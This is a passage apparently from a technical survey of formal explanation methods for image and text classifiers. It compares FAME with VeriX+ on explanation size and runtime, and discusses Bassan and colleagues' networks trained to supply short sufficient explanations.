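The greedy step frees feature 3 and then feature 1, bringing the two totals to 5 and 11. Freeing feature 2 as well would raise the first total to 12, which exceeds the first budget, so no method could free more than two of the three features.

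In other cases the greedy step takes fewer features than the budgets allow. Suppose both budgets are 10 and three features use (5, 5), (6, 3) and (3, 6) of them. The greedy step takes the first feature because it uses only half of each budget, and then neither of the others fits. Without the first feature, the other two would have fitted together, using (9, 9) in total.

The budgets also depend on the region over which FAME computes the bounds. If all features may vary, the bounds on a deep network can be so loose that no budget is left. FAME therefore computes bounds that hold when at most m features change at once, tries different values of m, and frees the largest batch it finds. It then recomputes the bounds with those features free and looks for another batch. When it finds no more, it tests the remaining features one at a time with the same kind of bounds.

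This last step continues until every remaining feature has failed the test, so the result is minimal relative to these bounds. Boumazouza and colleagues note that this rules out freeing any single feature, but that freeing several together might still succeed.

### Subset-minimal does not mean small

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+ on four small networks. In the "optimal" versions of FAME, an integer-programming solver finds the largest possible batch in each round. In the last version, VeriX+ uses the complete verifier Marabou to shorten the greedy version's result further. The first table gives the average number of features per explanation, and the second the average time in seconds.

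| Network | VeriX+ alone | One round, optimal | One round, greedy | Several rounds, optimal | Several rounds, greedy | Several rounds, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280.2 | 441.1 | 448.4 | 229.7 | 225.1 | 224.4 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 159.8 | 181.2 | 190.3 | 124.9 | 122.1 | 113.5 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313.4 | 236.9 | 243.2 | 331.8 | 332.7 | 332.7 |
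| GTSRB, convolutional | 338.3 | 372.7 | 379.3 | 322.4 | 322.4 | 322.4 |

| Network | VeriX+ alone | One round, optimal | One round, greedy | Several rounds, optimal | Several rounds, greedy | Several rounds, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 13.9 | 4.4 | 0.35 | 14.3 | 8.8 | 13.7 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 56.7 | 5.6 | 0.51 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 33.8 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 56.2 | 9.7 | 0.97 | 12.3 | 5.3 | 9.3 |
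| GTSRB, convolutional | 185.0 | 12.5 | 1.35 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 138.1 |

VeriX+ returns subset-minimal explanations if its verifier resolves every query, while FAME alone offers a weaker guarantee. Still, on the convolutional GTSRB network, FAME's explanations averaged 322 features and took 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 features and 185 seconds for VeriX+. On MNIST, FAME's explanations were 20% to 24% smaller. Finding a counterexample for every feature in an explanation shows only that none can be removed from that set, so a different set could still be smaller.

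The fully connected GTSRB network gave the opposite result. FAME's explanations averaged 333 features after several rounds, compared with 313 for VeriX+. Running VeriX+ on FAME's result removed almost nothing, because a long explanation can also be subset-minimal. A single round of FAME averaged only 237 to 243 features, although further rounds should only free more features and shorten the explanation. Boumazouza and colleagues do not explain the increase, but the averages may cover different images.

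Solving each round exactly does not make the whole method exact, because freeing the most features in one round can leave a worse starting point for the next. In a single round, the solver always freed more features than the greedy step. Over several rounds, however, the greedy version produced shorter explanations on both MNIST networks, averaging 225.1 features against 229.7 on one and 122.1 against 124.9 on the other.

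Boumazouza and colleagues also measured how far FAME's explanations might be from subset-minimal ones. They used attacks to find features that must stay because freeing them can change the class. The number of remaining features is an upper bound on how many could be superfluous. They then tested those features with VeriX+.

| Network | Candidates for removal | Features that VeriX+ removed |
|---|---|---|
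| MNIST, fully connected | 44.2 | 0.7 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 104.1 | 8.6 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 11.9 | 0.1 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 219.6 | 0.0 |

Boumazouza and colleagues report the number of candidates as the distance to minimality, but this is a worst-case figure. VeriX+ removed far fewer features. If Marabou settled every query, FAME's explanations were already nearly subset-minimal, although FAME did not prove this.

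Boumazouza and colleagues also applied FAME to 100 CIFAR-10 images and a larger network with two residual blocks, which add a layer's input to its output. This check was impossible there because the complete version of VeriX+ timed out or ran out of memory. One round of FAME freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average. Repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes, which still left more than half of the pixels fixed on average. For the full method, which includes the final tests of single pixels, the paper reports only 241 freed pixels. These tests can only free more pixels, so the two averages probably cover different images here as well.

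### Networks trained to give short reasons

Instead of searching for a short explanation of a finished network, one can train a network to supply its own. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues give a network a second output with a score between 0 and 1 for each input feature. The features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation S. During training, the network processes each input twice:

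1. It classifies the input and computes the scores.
2. It classifies a second version of the input, in which the features in S keep their values and the others change.

Training then minimizes a sum of three penalties:

L = L_pred + λ · L_faith + ξ · L_card

The first term penalizes predicting the wrong class, the second penalizes changing the class on the altered input, and the third penalizes high scores, which make S larger. The weights λ and ξ control the balance between these terms. A larger ξ gives shorter explanations, but they preserve the class less often.

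For images, Bassan and colleagues chose the changes with an attack that tries to change the predicted class without altering any pixel by more than 0.12. They then tested the explanations with such attacks on new images. The comparison includes Anchors, an older method called SIS that looks for small sufficient sets, and a search that uses the network's gradients, all three applied to networks with ordinary training. The table gives the average explanation size as a share of the input, and the share of explanations for which the attack failed to change the class.

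| Method | MNIST, size | MNIST, attack failed | CIFAR-10, size | CIFAR-10, attack failed | ImageNet, size | ImageNet, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explaining network | 1.42% | 99.3% | 12.99% | 90.4% | 0.46% | 80.9% |
| Anchors | 8.98% | 97.5% | 20.88% | 86.5% | 20.29% | 88.9% |
| SIS | 2.35% | 98.1% | 0.87% | 84.6% | 0.15% | 77.3% |
| Gradient search | 40.36% | 97.6% | 60.70% | 92.4% | 78.97% | 90.9% |

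The self-explaining network explains an MNIST digit with only about 11 pixels, in a tiny fraction of a second. But the evidence that its explanations are sufficient ranks lowest. A successful attack is a counterexample to sufficiency, so the roughly 19% of ImageNet explanations that were successfully attacked are not sufficient, and the other 81% remain unproven.

The training also changes the network being explained. Accuracy rose by 0.15 percentage points on MNIST, but fell by 1.96 on CIFAR-10 and by 4.7 on ImageNet. The method therefore cannot explain a network already in use unless its owner retrains it, and the retrained network may classify some cases differently.

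The size of the explanation depends strongly on how the other features change during training. On MNIST, explanations averaged 0.65% of the pixels when the other pixels took random values, and 23.69% when they were set to zero. Bassan and colleagues think setting pixels to zero produces inputs unlike any the network normally receives.

With text, random replacements were harder than blank ones for the self-explaining version of BERT, a language model. On film reviews, it kept 29% of the text when a blank token replaced the other words and 50% when random words did. The class stayed the same for 98% of the reviews with blank tokens and 96% with random words. Rules from Anchors kept only about 1% of the text, but they preserved the class for 40% of the reviews with blank tokens and 89% with random words.

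On a network small enough to verify, one could use training to find a candidate explanation and a verifier to check it. A single query would show whether the 11 pixels are sufficient. If they were, deletion would need at most 11 more queries to make the explanation subset-minimal, instead of the 784 needed when starting from the whole image. But each query would be hard, because nearly all the pixels would be free to vary.
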